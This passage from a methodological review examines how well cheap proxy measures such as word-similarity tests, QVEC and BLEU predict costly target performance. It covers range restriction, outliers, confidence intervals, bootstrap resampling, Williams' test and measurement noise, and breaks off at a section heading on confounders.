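*Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues, 2016) extended the two measures to vectors that place words from several languages in one space. The study covered 17 sets of vectors for English, Italian and Danish. The targets were sorting news articles by topic and parsing. The proxies were the extended measures and two established tests: similarity ratings for pairs of words from different languages, and the share of words whose nearest neighbour in the other language is the right translation.

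| Proxy | Document classification | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual word similarity | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Word translation | 0.07 | −0.29 |
| Multilingual QVEC | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Multilingual QVEC-CCA | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Both feature-based measures beat the established tests, but neither was best for both targets. Twelve of the 17 sets of word vectors came from variants of a single method, which gives all the translations of a word the same vector, so the correlations mostly describe that method. The paper's breakdown accounts for only 16 of the sets.

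Ammar and colleagues compared two methods of training word vectors on 59 languages. The same method scored higher on word translation, document classification and parsing, but its lead was much larger on word translation. The two methods scored 83.6 and 30.0 on word translation, 91.6 and 90.3 on document classification, and 48.8 and 48.4 on parsing.

Missing words can also make a proxy misleading. Similarity tests usually skip any pair that contains a word without a vector. In a comparison on 12 languages, one method scored 51.0 on an English similarity test and another scored 43.0. But the first had vectors for only 23% of the test pairs, while the second had them for 71%. On the words that all the methods covered, the second method scored higher. Evaluating on an application avoids this problem, because a missing vector lowers the score.

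### Sixty sets of vectors

*What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance* (Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky, 2018) used 60 sets of word vectors, the most of any of these studies. The sets combined three algorithms (CBOW, skip-gram and GloVe), five vector lengths from 25 to 500 and four kinds of context. The context was either the two words on each side of the target word or the words with a direct grammatical link to it, with or without a record of each neighbour's position or grammatical role.

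They measured seven word similarity scores, a large analogy test and eight applications. They also collected the nearest neighbours of 908 words and described these neighbours with 21 counts, such as how many were synonyms, misspellings, rare words or words with the same part of speech. Then they computed Spearman's rho between all these measures across the 60 sets.

The similarity and analogy scores correlated strongly with each other. They also correlated with performance on five of the applications: classifying the relation between two nouns, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, judging the sentiment of sentences and of whole reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlations with part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named entity recognition were low. The paper shows the correlations as shades of colour on a chart, so the overall pattern is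 easier to see than the differences between proxies.

The study by Rogers and colleagues is the best reason to think that the poor results for labelling in other studies are real. It deliberately used simple programs for the applications, because a complex one can smooth out the differences between vectors. In one comparison of 500-number vectors, skip-gram scored 78.2 on chunking and GloVe scored 66.1, a large enough difference for a proxy to predict. This answers the doubt raised by Schnabel and colleagues' chunker, which hardly depended on its vectors.

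The three labelling tasks correlated highly with counts of neighbours that share a word's grammatical form, stem or affixes, or part of speech. The other five applications correlated with counts of neighbours linked by meaning, such as synonyms. These two kinds of count were mostly negatively correlated, which would explain why one test rarely works for both groups of tasks.

But the counts do not predict labelling accuracy on their own. In the same comparison of 500-number vectors, GloVe had the highest count of neighbours with the same part of speech (35.5, against 31.7 for skip-gram) but the lowest tagging accuracy (83.8%, against 87.9%). Rogers and colleagues conclude that this kind of information is necessary but not sufficient. They suggest that skip-gram did better because its neighbourhoods include more rare words and more words that never occur near the target word. This is plausible,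 but they proposed it after seeing the result, and 21 counts and eight applications gave them 168 correlations from which to build an explanation.

### Objections to similarity and analogy tests

A low correlation with an application may be due to flaws in the proxy itself. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* lists several weaknesses besides the confusion of similarity with relatedness. Each word pair has a single rating, even if its words have several senses. WordSim-353 rates "bank" and "money" 8.5 out of 10, so vectors that reflect the bank of a river lose points. The collections are also small, averaging about 780 pairs, and have no standard split between tuning and test data, so researchers who adjust vectors to raise the similarity score are tuning on the test data.

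The paper also discusses which kind of similarity vectors should capture. For a part-of-speech tagger, "cat" and "man" are alike because both are nouns. Vectors trained for tagging may place them close together, and a similarity test based on meaning would count this as an error.

Word frequency also distorts the scores. Schnabel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell frequent words from rare ones using only their vectors, all scaled to the same length. For GloVe and TSCCA, it was almost always right when the cutoff was 1,000 occurrences or fewer. So two words can have a high cosine partly because they are about equally common.

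Cosine similarity uses the whole vector, while a trained program can learn to rely on the few positions, or combinations of positions, that matter for its task. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016), in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, therefore tested vectors with a trained classifier. They generated 100,000 sentences in an artificial language and used the classifier to predict which contexts a word could occur in. In one experiment, two groups of words had the same overall counts of left and right neighbours but occurred in different combinations of them. The classifier got all four test words right with skip-gram vectors but only two with CBOW vectors, no better than guessing. Such a test can show whether vectors contain the information, but the experiment did not check whether its results predict performance in real applications.

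Analogy tests look like a different kind of proxy, since they ask about relations between words. The usual method answers "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?" by computing b − a + a\* and finding the word whose vector lies closest to the result. If all vectors have length 1, this is the same as finding the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)

*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* notes that an analogy score is a combination of word similarities, so the objections to similarity tests also apply to it.

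Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, also objected that nearest neighbours alone can produce the right answer. If "big" and "biggest" have similar vectors, they nearly cancel in the formula for "big is to biggest as small is to what?", and the answer is the word closest to "small". The standard scoring rule excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. If "smallest" is the nearest remaining word, the answer is marked correct whether or not the vectors represent the relation between an adjective and its superlative. The strong correlation that Rogers and colleagues found between analogy and similarity scores fits this account, so reporting both kinds of score gives less independent evidence than it may seem to.

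These objections show that the tests are poor measures of word meaning, but the tests may still be good proxies, because a flawed measure can put models in the right order. The similarity scores in the study by Rogers and colleagues have all these flaws and still tracked five of the eight applications.

### Does a match between test and task explain the pattern?

One explanation for the mixed results is that a proxy works when whatever raises its score also helps the application. Scores on similarity tests and WikiSem500 depend on meaning, and they correlate with performance on sentiment and topic classification. Tagging depends on grammatical class, and its performance correlates with how often neighbours share a part of speech. On this view, the negative results of Chiu and colleagues don't conflict with the positive results for sentiment, because they concern different applications.

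At this coarse level the explanation holds up well, but it fails on several closer comparisons:

- The grammar features in QVEC-CCA are shares of part-of-speech labels, which is as close a match to part-of-speech tagging as a proxy could have. The correlation was only 0.23.
- The meaning features record whether a word denotes an animal, a food or a motion, and nothing about whether it is favourable. Their correlation with sentiment was 0.93.
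- WordSim-353, which mixes similarity with relatedness, had the highest correlation with parsing. SimLex-999 had a negative one, although it was the only collection that did well in all three labelling tasks in the study by Chiu and colleagues.
- Named entity recognition requires telling people from places, which is a matter of meaning, but in the study by Rogers and colleagues it behaved like tagging.

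Another explanation is that some vectors are better than others on almost any reasonable test. Random projection, for example, does badly at nearly everything. If a population includes such vectors and the application's performance depends heavily on vector quality, almost every proxy will correlate with the target. This fits the results of Schnabel and colleagues and could account for the unexpected link between QVEC-CCA and sentiment. It cannot explain the results of Rogers and colleagues, where similarity scores correlated with one group of applications but not the other across the same 60 vector sets. Both explanations are probably partly true. Matching the test to the task is a sensible way to choose a candidate proxy, but researchers still need to measure its correlation with the target.

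### How much a few sets of vectors can show

The number of models limits all these comparisons. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for some of the published correlations, calculated as if the sets of vectors were independent.

| Proxy and target | Sets of vectors | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSem500, sentiment | 6 | 0.97 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| QVEC-CCA, sentiment | 21 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
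| MEN, sentiment | 21 | 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| Multilingual QVEC-CCA, documents | 17 | 0.90 | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| Multilingual QVEC-CCA, parsing | 17 | 0.27 | −0.24 to 0.67 |
| QVEC-CCA, part of speech | 21 | 0.23 | −0.22 to 0.60 |
| WordSim-353, part of speech | 21 | −0.38 | −0.70 to 0.06 |

The intervals support the strong positive results. For QVEC-CCA on sentiment and document classification, even the lower ends are high, and its sentiment interval does not overlap with MEN's. The results for tagging and parsing are much less certain. The interval for QVEC-CCA and tagging runs from a weak negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one, so QVEC-CCA could be a useless proxy for tagging or a decent one. The negative relationship between WordSim-353 and tagging is also unconfirmed.

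The true uncertainty is larger because the sets are not independent. Twelve variants of one multilingual method provide less evidence than 12 separate methods. The 60 sets in Rogers and colleagues' study come from only three algorithms, and their vector lengths differ by a factor of 20. If short vectors do worse on most measures, length alone would produce positive correlations between the measures. Random variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. Rogers and colleagues point out that most work on word vectors reports fewer than ten models, each trained only once.

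The positive results for QVEC, QVEC-CCA and WikiSem500 may also be too optimistic, because each proxy's designers chose the applications on which to test it. This is less of a concern for the result of Rogers and colleagues on ordinary similarity tests, because they were not promoting those tests.

### Speech and sentence embeddings

All the vectors in these studies give a word one fixed list of numbers, so the correlations were measured only on vectors of this kind. Many current systems use sentence embeddings, in which a single vector represents a whole sentence or passage. The usual proxy is again agreement with human ratings, now of how similar two sentences are. It typically stands in for performance on classification or on retrieval, which means finding the passage that answers a query.

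Like "coffee" and "cup", a question and the passage that answers it are closely related but do not mean the same thing. A retrieval system needs their vectors to be close together, but a strict similarity rating for the pair would be low. Improving the rating-based score could therefore leave retrieval unchanged or make it worse. This is a prediction from the word-vector results, and a team would have to check it by measuring the rating-based score and retrieval performance on the same sentence models.

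A similar check on embeddings of short stretches of speech gave only moderate agreement. Algayres, Zaiem and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the reliability of acoustic speech embeddings*, compared 17 methods on five collections of recordings in four languages. The two proxies were ABX, which checks whether a recording is nearer to one of the same sounds than to one of different sounds, and mean average precision, which measures how well distance separates matching pairs from the rest. The target task was to estimate how often each stretch of speech occurs in a collection without a transcript.

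The squared correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.53 (|r| from about 0.57 to 0.73), excluding a reference method that uses the true transcription. One method that learned without labels ranked second of 16 on the target, seventh on ABX and 14th on mean average precision, so a team that shortlisted by mean average precision would have rejected it.

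## Choosing the models and estimating the correlation

The word-vector studies computed their correlations over six to 60 sets of vectors, and many of the confidence intervals were wide. A team testing a proxy on its own models also has to decide which models to include and whether to correlate model averages or scores on single outputs. It then has to estimate how uncertain the correlation is and how much of the variation in its scores is noise. Researchers have no standard way of doing this. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures for generated text, finds that researchers validate new measures on different tasks, with different coefficients and significance tests, and against human ratings of differing quality.

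### How many models

The standard error of a correlation is its typical random error from one sample of models to another. For n models it is roughly

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

A weak correlation has a standard error of about 0.33 with ten models and 0.1 with 100. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which compares benchmarks for current language models, leaves out a benchmark with scores for only 26 models. Every remaining pair of benchmarks has more than 100 models in common, which keeps the standard error below about 0.1.

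Most comparisons use far fewer models, because few models have scores on both measures. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests how well language models write tree-shaped expressions as text and read them back. The models' reading scores correlate with four categories of public benchmarks at ρ = 0.82 to 0.95, but each benchmark covers only seven to ten models.

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used even fewer models. It asks language models to predict what will happen next to civilizations in the strategy game Freeciv, identify the rulers' traits, and say what a given change would do. The paper proposes the combined score as a proxy for skill at forecasting real events and correlates it with public forecasting leaderboards. The table gives ranges because some models have several leaderboard entries.

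| Leaderboard | Models | r | r with one model left out | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament | 4 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.083–0.125 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.025 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.017 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | 0.67–0.91 | 0.067 |

The permutation p-value is the share of all possible pairings of proxy scores with target scores that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. Four models allow only 24 pairings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24 = 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even for a perfect correlation.

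Leaving out one model at a time shows whether the correlation depends on a single model, but it can miss a correlation that depends on two. The Metaculus panel has three strong models, with leaderboard scores of 12.9 to 15.8, and two weak ones, with scores of 5.8 and −0.3. If only one weak model is left out, the other still keeps the correlation high. With both left out, r is 0.68, but three models are too few to estimate it reliably.

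Li and colleagues also pooled the four panels in one permutation test that kept each model's results together. The test gave r = 0.73 and p = 0.009 over ten distinct models, which is better evidence than any single panel. But they chose which leaderboard entries to count after looking at existing results, so the p-value is probably somewhat too low. The data support a positive correlation between the two kinds of score but don't establish that it is as high as 0.95.

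### How wide a range of quality

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose that the target follows a straight line in the proxy, plus scatter that is equally large everywhere. In a subset of models with similar proxy scores, the line accounts for less variation while the scatter stays the same, so the correlation is lower. This effect is called range restriction. If R is the correlation over all models, and u is the standard deviation of the proxy in the subset divided by its standard deviation over all models, the correlation in the subset is

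r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

With R = 0.90 and a third of the spread, the numerator is 0.30 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.09) = 0.53, so r = 0.57. With half the spread, r is 0.72. The proxy's errors in points are as large in the subset as before, but the models' scores are closer together, so the same errors lower the correlation.

*Beyond Correlation* (2024) found this effect in measures that predict how people rate the quality of audio recordings. When it split the recordings into two or four bands by human rating, the correlations dropped sharply within the bands.

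Solving the formula for R gives a correction, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* states as

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

Personnel researchers use this correction because they have job performance ratings only for the people a company hired. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that the correction requires accurate estimates of both spreads, which few of the original studies reported. It also gives the rule that if the spread is half as large, the correlation should be doubled. This rule is roughly right only for weak correlations. When the spread is halved, the correction raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.38, but raises 0.60 only to 0.83.

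The formula also assumes that somebody selected the subset by its proxy scores. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* calls this direct restriction and gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students based only on an entrance exam. In indirect restriction, selection depends on a third variable, and a different correction is needed. Published language models are an example, since their makers choose which ones to release for many reasons. A team therefore does better to measure the correlation on models that vary about as much as its real candidates.

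Selection can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories. Across 188 models, most of them well known, ρ was −0.635, but across the full leaderboard of 4,576 models it was about +0.5. Range restriction as described by the formula cannot explain this reversal, because it can shrink a correlation but not change its sign. One possible cause is that models become well known by being good at one of the two skills. This excludes models that are weak at both, and among the rest, strength in one skill tends to go with weakness in the other.

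Adding models can lower a correlation too. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023) tested proxies for the quality of the vectors that image classifiers produce. Several proxies correlated well with accuracy across about 30 models, each chosen for having the best accuracy for its size or speed, but many of the correlations fell to near zero across more than 1,000 models. The larger comparison included many poor models and also used fewer images to compute the proxies, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

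A low correlation in a small subset of systems may also be due to chance. The organisers of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) found that translation metrics agreed well with human ratings over all systems but poorly over the best four. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, sorted the systems by human rating and computed the correlation r for every group of four neighbours. For German-to-English, one metric had r = 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and r = −1 for the top four. r was just as erratic for groups of middling systems as for groups of strong ones. With four similar systems, r mostly reflects noise, so it can't show whether a metric fails on good translations.

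### Outliers

An outlier is a model that is much better or worse than the rest. In the invented table of five models, model E alone raised r from 0.60 to 0.98. Mathur and colleagues looked for the same effect among the WMT systems. The table shows r for three metrics before and after they removed the outliers. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. ESIM is a trained neural network that compares the same two texts. YiSi-2 compares the translation with the original sentence instead of a reference.

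| Languages | Systems | Outliers | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English to Russian | 12 | 1 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English to German, YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings only because it gave low scores to the outliers, systems whose translations were very bad. Among the other 20 systems, its scores did not track the ratings. BLEU's correlation was only 0.02 below ESIM's with the outliers included, but 0.12 below without them. For Gujarati to English, removing the outlier raised the correlations because most metrics had scored that system too high.

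Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the target scores s in three steps:

1. Compute MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|), a measure of spread.
2. Compute z = (s − median(s)) / MAD for each model.
3. Remove models for which z is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

The five target scores in the invented table are 71, 70, 73, 72 and 84. Their median is 72, the distances from it are 1, 2, 1, 0 and 12, and the median distance is 1. MAD is therefore 1.483, and model E has z = 12/1.483 = 8.1, far beyond the cutoff. The more familiar method, which divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation, gives E a value of 10/5.7 = 1.75 and keeps it, because E's own score inflates the standard deviation.

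The method identifies outliers from the target scores alone. If a model has an ordinary target score but a strange proxy score, the error is in the proxy, and removing the model would make the proxy look better than it is. In the Gujarati case, the proxy's mistake about the worst system is also evidence about the proxy, so a team should report the correlation both with and without outliers.

Rank correlations limit the influence of an outlier but also conceal large errors. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, describe two translation metrics that both had a Spearman's ρ of 0.965 over the same Spanish-to-English systems. The metrics' Pearson's r values differed, at 0.881 and 0.971, mainly because they misjudged the worst system by different amounts.

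### Errors when a threshold decides

Researchers often accept a new translation system if its BLEU score is higher by some margin. Mathur and colleagues checked how often this rule agrees with human judgments, using 1,362 pairs of systems. When the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant, people still judged one system to be better in half of the pairs. When it was significant but smaller than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half. Between 3 and 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were equally good.

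Published improvements are typically 1 to 2 BLEU points, so a margin high enough to exclude false improvements would also reject most real ones, while one low enough to admit the real ones would filter out very little. Three of the five metrics in this comparison, including ESIM, made fewer errors than BLEU. But more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five, so agreement between two proxies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

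### Model averages or single outputs

A researcher can correlate the two measures over models or over their outputs. Let xᵢⱼ be the proxy score of model i on input j, and zᵢⱼ the target score, for N models and M inputs. The system-level correlation first averages over inputs:

r(system) = corr(x̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ) over the N models, where x̄ᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ and z̄ᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

The item-level correlation compares the N outputs for each input and then averages over the inputs:

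r(item) = (1/M) Σⱼ corr(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ), with each correlation over the N models

These are the definitions in Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. (Deutsch is also an author of *Ties Matter*.)

The system-level correlation is usually higher than the item-level correlation because averaging reduces noise. Suppose that real differences between models have a variance of 1, and that each individual score on either measure contains independent noise with a variance of 9. The item-level correlation is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging over 100 inputs cuts the noise variance to 0.09, which raises the system-level correlation to 1/1.09 = 0.92. A proxy that is almost useless for choosing between two outputs can therefore be excellent for choosing between two models.

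Averaging does not cancel errors that recur across inputs. If a proxy scores long outputs too high and one model always writes long outputs, that model's average score will be too high however many inputs the team uses.

Some researchers skip the grouping by input and compute one correlation over all outputs. The result can be badly misleading, as an invented example with three inputs, from easy to hard, shows:

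| Model | Target scores | Average | Proxy scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 3 | 6 | 7, 4, 1 | 4 |
| B | 8, 5, 2 | 5 | 8, 5, 2 | 5 |
| C | 7, 4, 1 | 4 | 9, 6, 3 | 6 |

The proxy ranks the models in exactly the wrong order, both on average and on every input, so both correlations defined above are −1. Across all nine outputs, however, r is 0.80, because the proxy's scores also reflect how easy each input is.

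Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, computed system-level and sentence-level correlations on the same data. Nine systems had written texts from 223 inputs, and three automatic metrics and people had scored them. At the system level, the only statistically significant correlation was between METEOR and human ratings of whether the text conveyed the right content. At the sentence level, every correlation was significant. METEOR's correlation with the same rating was 0.73, and the others were between 0.49 and 0.59. The difference in significance comes mostly from the number of points. With nine points and no correction for multiple tests, ρ must reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, but with thousands of texts, even a small correlation is significant.

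The choice between system-level and item-level correlation should depend on the decision the metric will be used to make. A team that picks one model out of 25 needs the system-level correlation, while a program that generates several answers and shows the user the best one needs the item-level correlation.

### A confidence interval from a formula

The standard interval for a correlation uses the Fisher transformation. It stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the random error is about equally large everywhere:

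z = arctanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The ends of the 95% interval are

tanh(z ± 1.96 · c / √(n − b))

where b is 3 for Pearson's r and Spearman's rho, and 4 for Kendall's tau. The constant c is 1 for r, √(1 + ρ²/2) for rho and √0.437 for tau.

Chiu and colleagues found ρ = −0.57 between the similarity collection MTurk-287 and chunking, over nine sets of vectors. The unrounded value is −0.567, which gives z = −0.643 and c = 1.077. The margin is 1.96 × 1.077/√6 = 0.862, so the interval on the stretched scale runs from −1.505 to 0.219, which transforms back to −0.91 to 0.22. The results from these nine models are therefore compatible with both a strong negative and a weak positive correlation.

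The interval shrinks slowly as the number of models grows. For an observed Pearson's r of 0.70 it is:

| Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

The interval of −0.91 to 0.22 is only a rough guide, because several assumptions behind the formula fail for the nine word-vector models. The formula treats the models as a random sample, but Chiu and colleagues picked the window sizes, and the interval does not reflect how much the correlation depends on that choice. It assumes independent points, but models that differ in only one setting are closely related. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, but nine values along a smooth curve may not. The formula also cannot give an interval for a perfect correlation, such as the 1.00 between SimLex-999 and chunking, because arctanh(1)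 is infinite.

### Resampling the models and the inputs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. It treats the available data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. Deutsch and colleagues adapted it to tables of scores with a row for each model and a column for each input:

1. Draw N models at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
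2. Draw M inputs in the same way.
3. Build new proxy and target tables from the chosen rows and columns, and compute the correlation.
4. Repeat this many times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 95% interval.

Without step 2, the interval covers uncertainty about the models for a fixed set of inputs, and without step 1, it covers uncertainty about the inputs for a fixed set of models. A team that wants to use a proxy on new models and new inputs needs both steps.

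Deutsch and colleagues tested the methods on three collections of summaries with human ratings. The collections had 58, 16 and 25 summarization systems and 48, 100 and 100 inputs, respectively. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers split the systems and the inputs into random halves, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other half. The table gives the share of trials in which the interval contained that correlation.

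| Method | TAC'08, system | TAC'08, item | Fabbri, system | Fabbri, item | Bhandari, system | Bhandari, item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher formula | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap over models | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Bootstrap over inputs | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Bootstrap over both | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

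Resampling both models and test inputs gave confidence intervals with coverage closest to 95%, and Deutsch and colleagues recommend it. Resampling only inputs did worst at the system level, which indicates that more of the uncertainty comes from the choice of models. A team with a fixed budget therefore has reason to add models before test inputs.

The 95% benchmark is strict because an ideal 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the estimate from an equally large new sample only about 83% of the time, since the new estimate has its own random error. By the 83% standard, resampling only the models gives reasonable intervals at the system level, and resampling both models and inputs gives intervals that are often too wide. But the wider intervals suit a team that wants to know what correlation it will see on its own models. By either standard, resampling only the inputs gives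 intervals that are too narrow.

The estimates for ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, remain uncertain. The interval for its system-level Kendall's tau was 0.49 to 0.74 on the collection with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 on the one with 16. The wider interval means that ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order, though Deutsch and colleagues think the true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme.

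The bootstrap is also unreliable for very few models. A resample of nine models contains fewer than six different ones on average. With four models, one resample in 64 consists of a single model drawn four times, so its correlation is undefined. For word vectors, the proxy uses word pairs and the target uses sentences, so the team has to draw the two kinds of input separately.

A confidence interval does not correct for a poor choice of population. For the 188 models in *BenchScope*, the bootstrap interval for the correlation between MATH and MuSR runs from −0.714 to −0.540, but the correlation over all 4,576 models on the leaderboard is about +0.5. The bootstrap estimates how much the correlation would vary across samples like those 188 models, and the full leaderboard is a different population.

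### Testing whether one proxy beats another

If one proxy correlates with the target at 0.90 and another at 0.80, the difference may still be due to chance. Comparing the two confidence intervals is not a valid test, because both correlations use the same models and target scores. They therefore share much of their random error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Graham and Baldwin point out that the difference may not be significant even if one correlation differs significantly from zero and the other does not.

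They recommend Williams' test, which takes the shared error into account. Let r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the correlations of proxies 1 and 2 with the target, and r₁₂ the correlation between the proxies. Then

t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₃ + r₂₃)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

The result follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For example, two proxies might correlate with the costly metric at 0.90 and 0.80 across 20 models. If the proxies correlate with each other at 0.90, t is 2.11, above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.74. If they correlate at only 0.70, t is 1.37, which is not significant. With ten models, t is only 1.35 even when the proxies correlate with each other at 0.90, and the threshold rises to 1.89.

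Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in a 2012 translation competition. The other metric was significantly better in only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU, and no metric was significantly better than BLEU for every language pair. For Spanish to English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. Graham and Baldwin also advise against ranking proxies by how many others they beat, because the test detects differences more easily between similar proxies.

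Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores and often misses real differences when correlations are moderate. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by computing ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, on a random part of each summary and comparing it with ROUGE-1 on the full summary, which should be the better proxy. Williams' test almost never detected the difference. In the 2019 German-to-English translation data, where correlations averaged 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences in 231 comparisons. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found only three.

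A permutation test detected the damage most often. It works as follows:

1. Put both proxies on the same scale, and compute the difference between their correlations with the target.
2. For each output, toss a coin and swap the two proxies' scores if it lands heads.
3. Compute the difference between the correlations again.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a larger difference than the original one.

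If the proxies were equally good, swapping their scores would make no systematic difference, so a large original difference would be unusual. In their summarization data, Deutsch and colleagues found that two newer metrics, QAEval and BERTScore, beat ROUGE in some settings and that no other metric did so consistently.

Swapping scores for individual outputs works only if both proxies scored the same outputs. Two word-similarity collections contain different word pairs, so a researcher can swap only whole models' scores, and the conclusion then holds only for those collections. A team that tests many proxies should also lower its significance threshold. With ten comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. The open-source Python package nlpstats includes code for Williams' test at either level of correlation.

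### Noise in the measurements

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. How much depends on the reliability of each measure, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from lasting differences between models. A team can estimate reliability by measuring the same models twice and correlating the two sets of scores. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

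observed r = true r × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of target)

Measurement error in the proxy and the target lowers the observed correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. With a true correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.8 for the proxy and 0.6 for the target, the observed correlation will be around 0.90 × √0.48 = 0.62. A reader could easily conclude that the proxy is mediocre, when much of the problem is that the target is poorly measured.

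Measurement noise attenuates the correlation more when the models are similar, because the noise stays the same while the real differences between models shrink. A measure with a reliability of 0.9 across a wide range of models has a reliability of 0.5 among models whose true scores have a third of the standard deviation.

In the word-vector data, reliability differs greatly between targets. The nine scores of Chiu and colleagues have a standard deviation of 1.93 points for chunking and 0.47 for named entities. If the noise is normally distributed, the median differences between runs that Reimers and Gurevych measured (0.17 and 0.38 points) correspond to standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.40. The reliability is then about 0.99 for chunking but only 0.3 for named entities, so even a perfect proxy would be expected to correlate with a single run of named entity scores at no more than √0.3 =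 0.55. SimLex-999 reached 0.85. Either the simpler network that Chiu and colleagues used was less noisy than the ones Reimers and Gurevych studied, which is probable, or the high correlation was partly luck. Repeated runs would have shown how noisy the simpler network was.

Averaging k runs raises the reliability from a to

ka / (1 + (k − 1)a)

Averaging four runs of the target raises its reliability from 0.6 to 0.86, which raises the observed correlation in the example above from 0.62 to 0.75. Training the application several times for each model therefore reduces attenuation. It also guards against ranking errors, since a single run can put two models in the wrong order and make the proxy look wrong when the error is in the target.

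The claim being tested determines which part of the training to repeat. To find out whether a proxy can pick the best of several finished sets of word vectors, a team should keep each set fixed and retrain only the application. To find out whether the proxy can pick the best window size, it should retrain the vectors as well, because vectors from a lucky random start may score well on both measures. This shared error would raise the correlation, and the attenuation formula does not correct for it because it assumes independent errors.

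A team can also estimate the correlation with a noise-free target by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the target's reliability. If it plans to compute the proxy only once per model, it should not correct for the proxy's noise, since that noise will affect its decisions. When the target's reliability is low, the correction becomes erratic and can even give a correlation above 1. Repeating the target measurement for a handful of models is often enough to tell whether noise is a serious problem, and it leaves more of the budget for additional models.

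Human ratings are noisy because raters disagree. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a paper on automatic evaluation with language models, not the audio study with a similar name, reports a case where the correlation is 0.49 for median ratings and 0.60 for mean ratings. It also finds that when raters disagree a lot, a language model can seem to agree with their combined rating better than the raters agree with one another. Attenuation may explain this, because a combined rating is less noisy than a single person's, so the result does not show that the language model judges better than a person.

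## Separating the proxy's signal from model family, size and general ability

A confidence interval describes random error, so it can be narrow even when the proxy and the target correlate only because both depend on something else, such as model size. Such a factor, called a confounder, can create a correlation, hide one or reverse its sign.

### A correlation that changes sign

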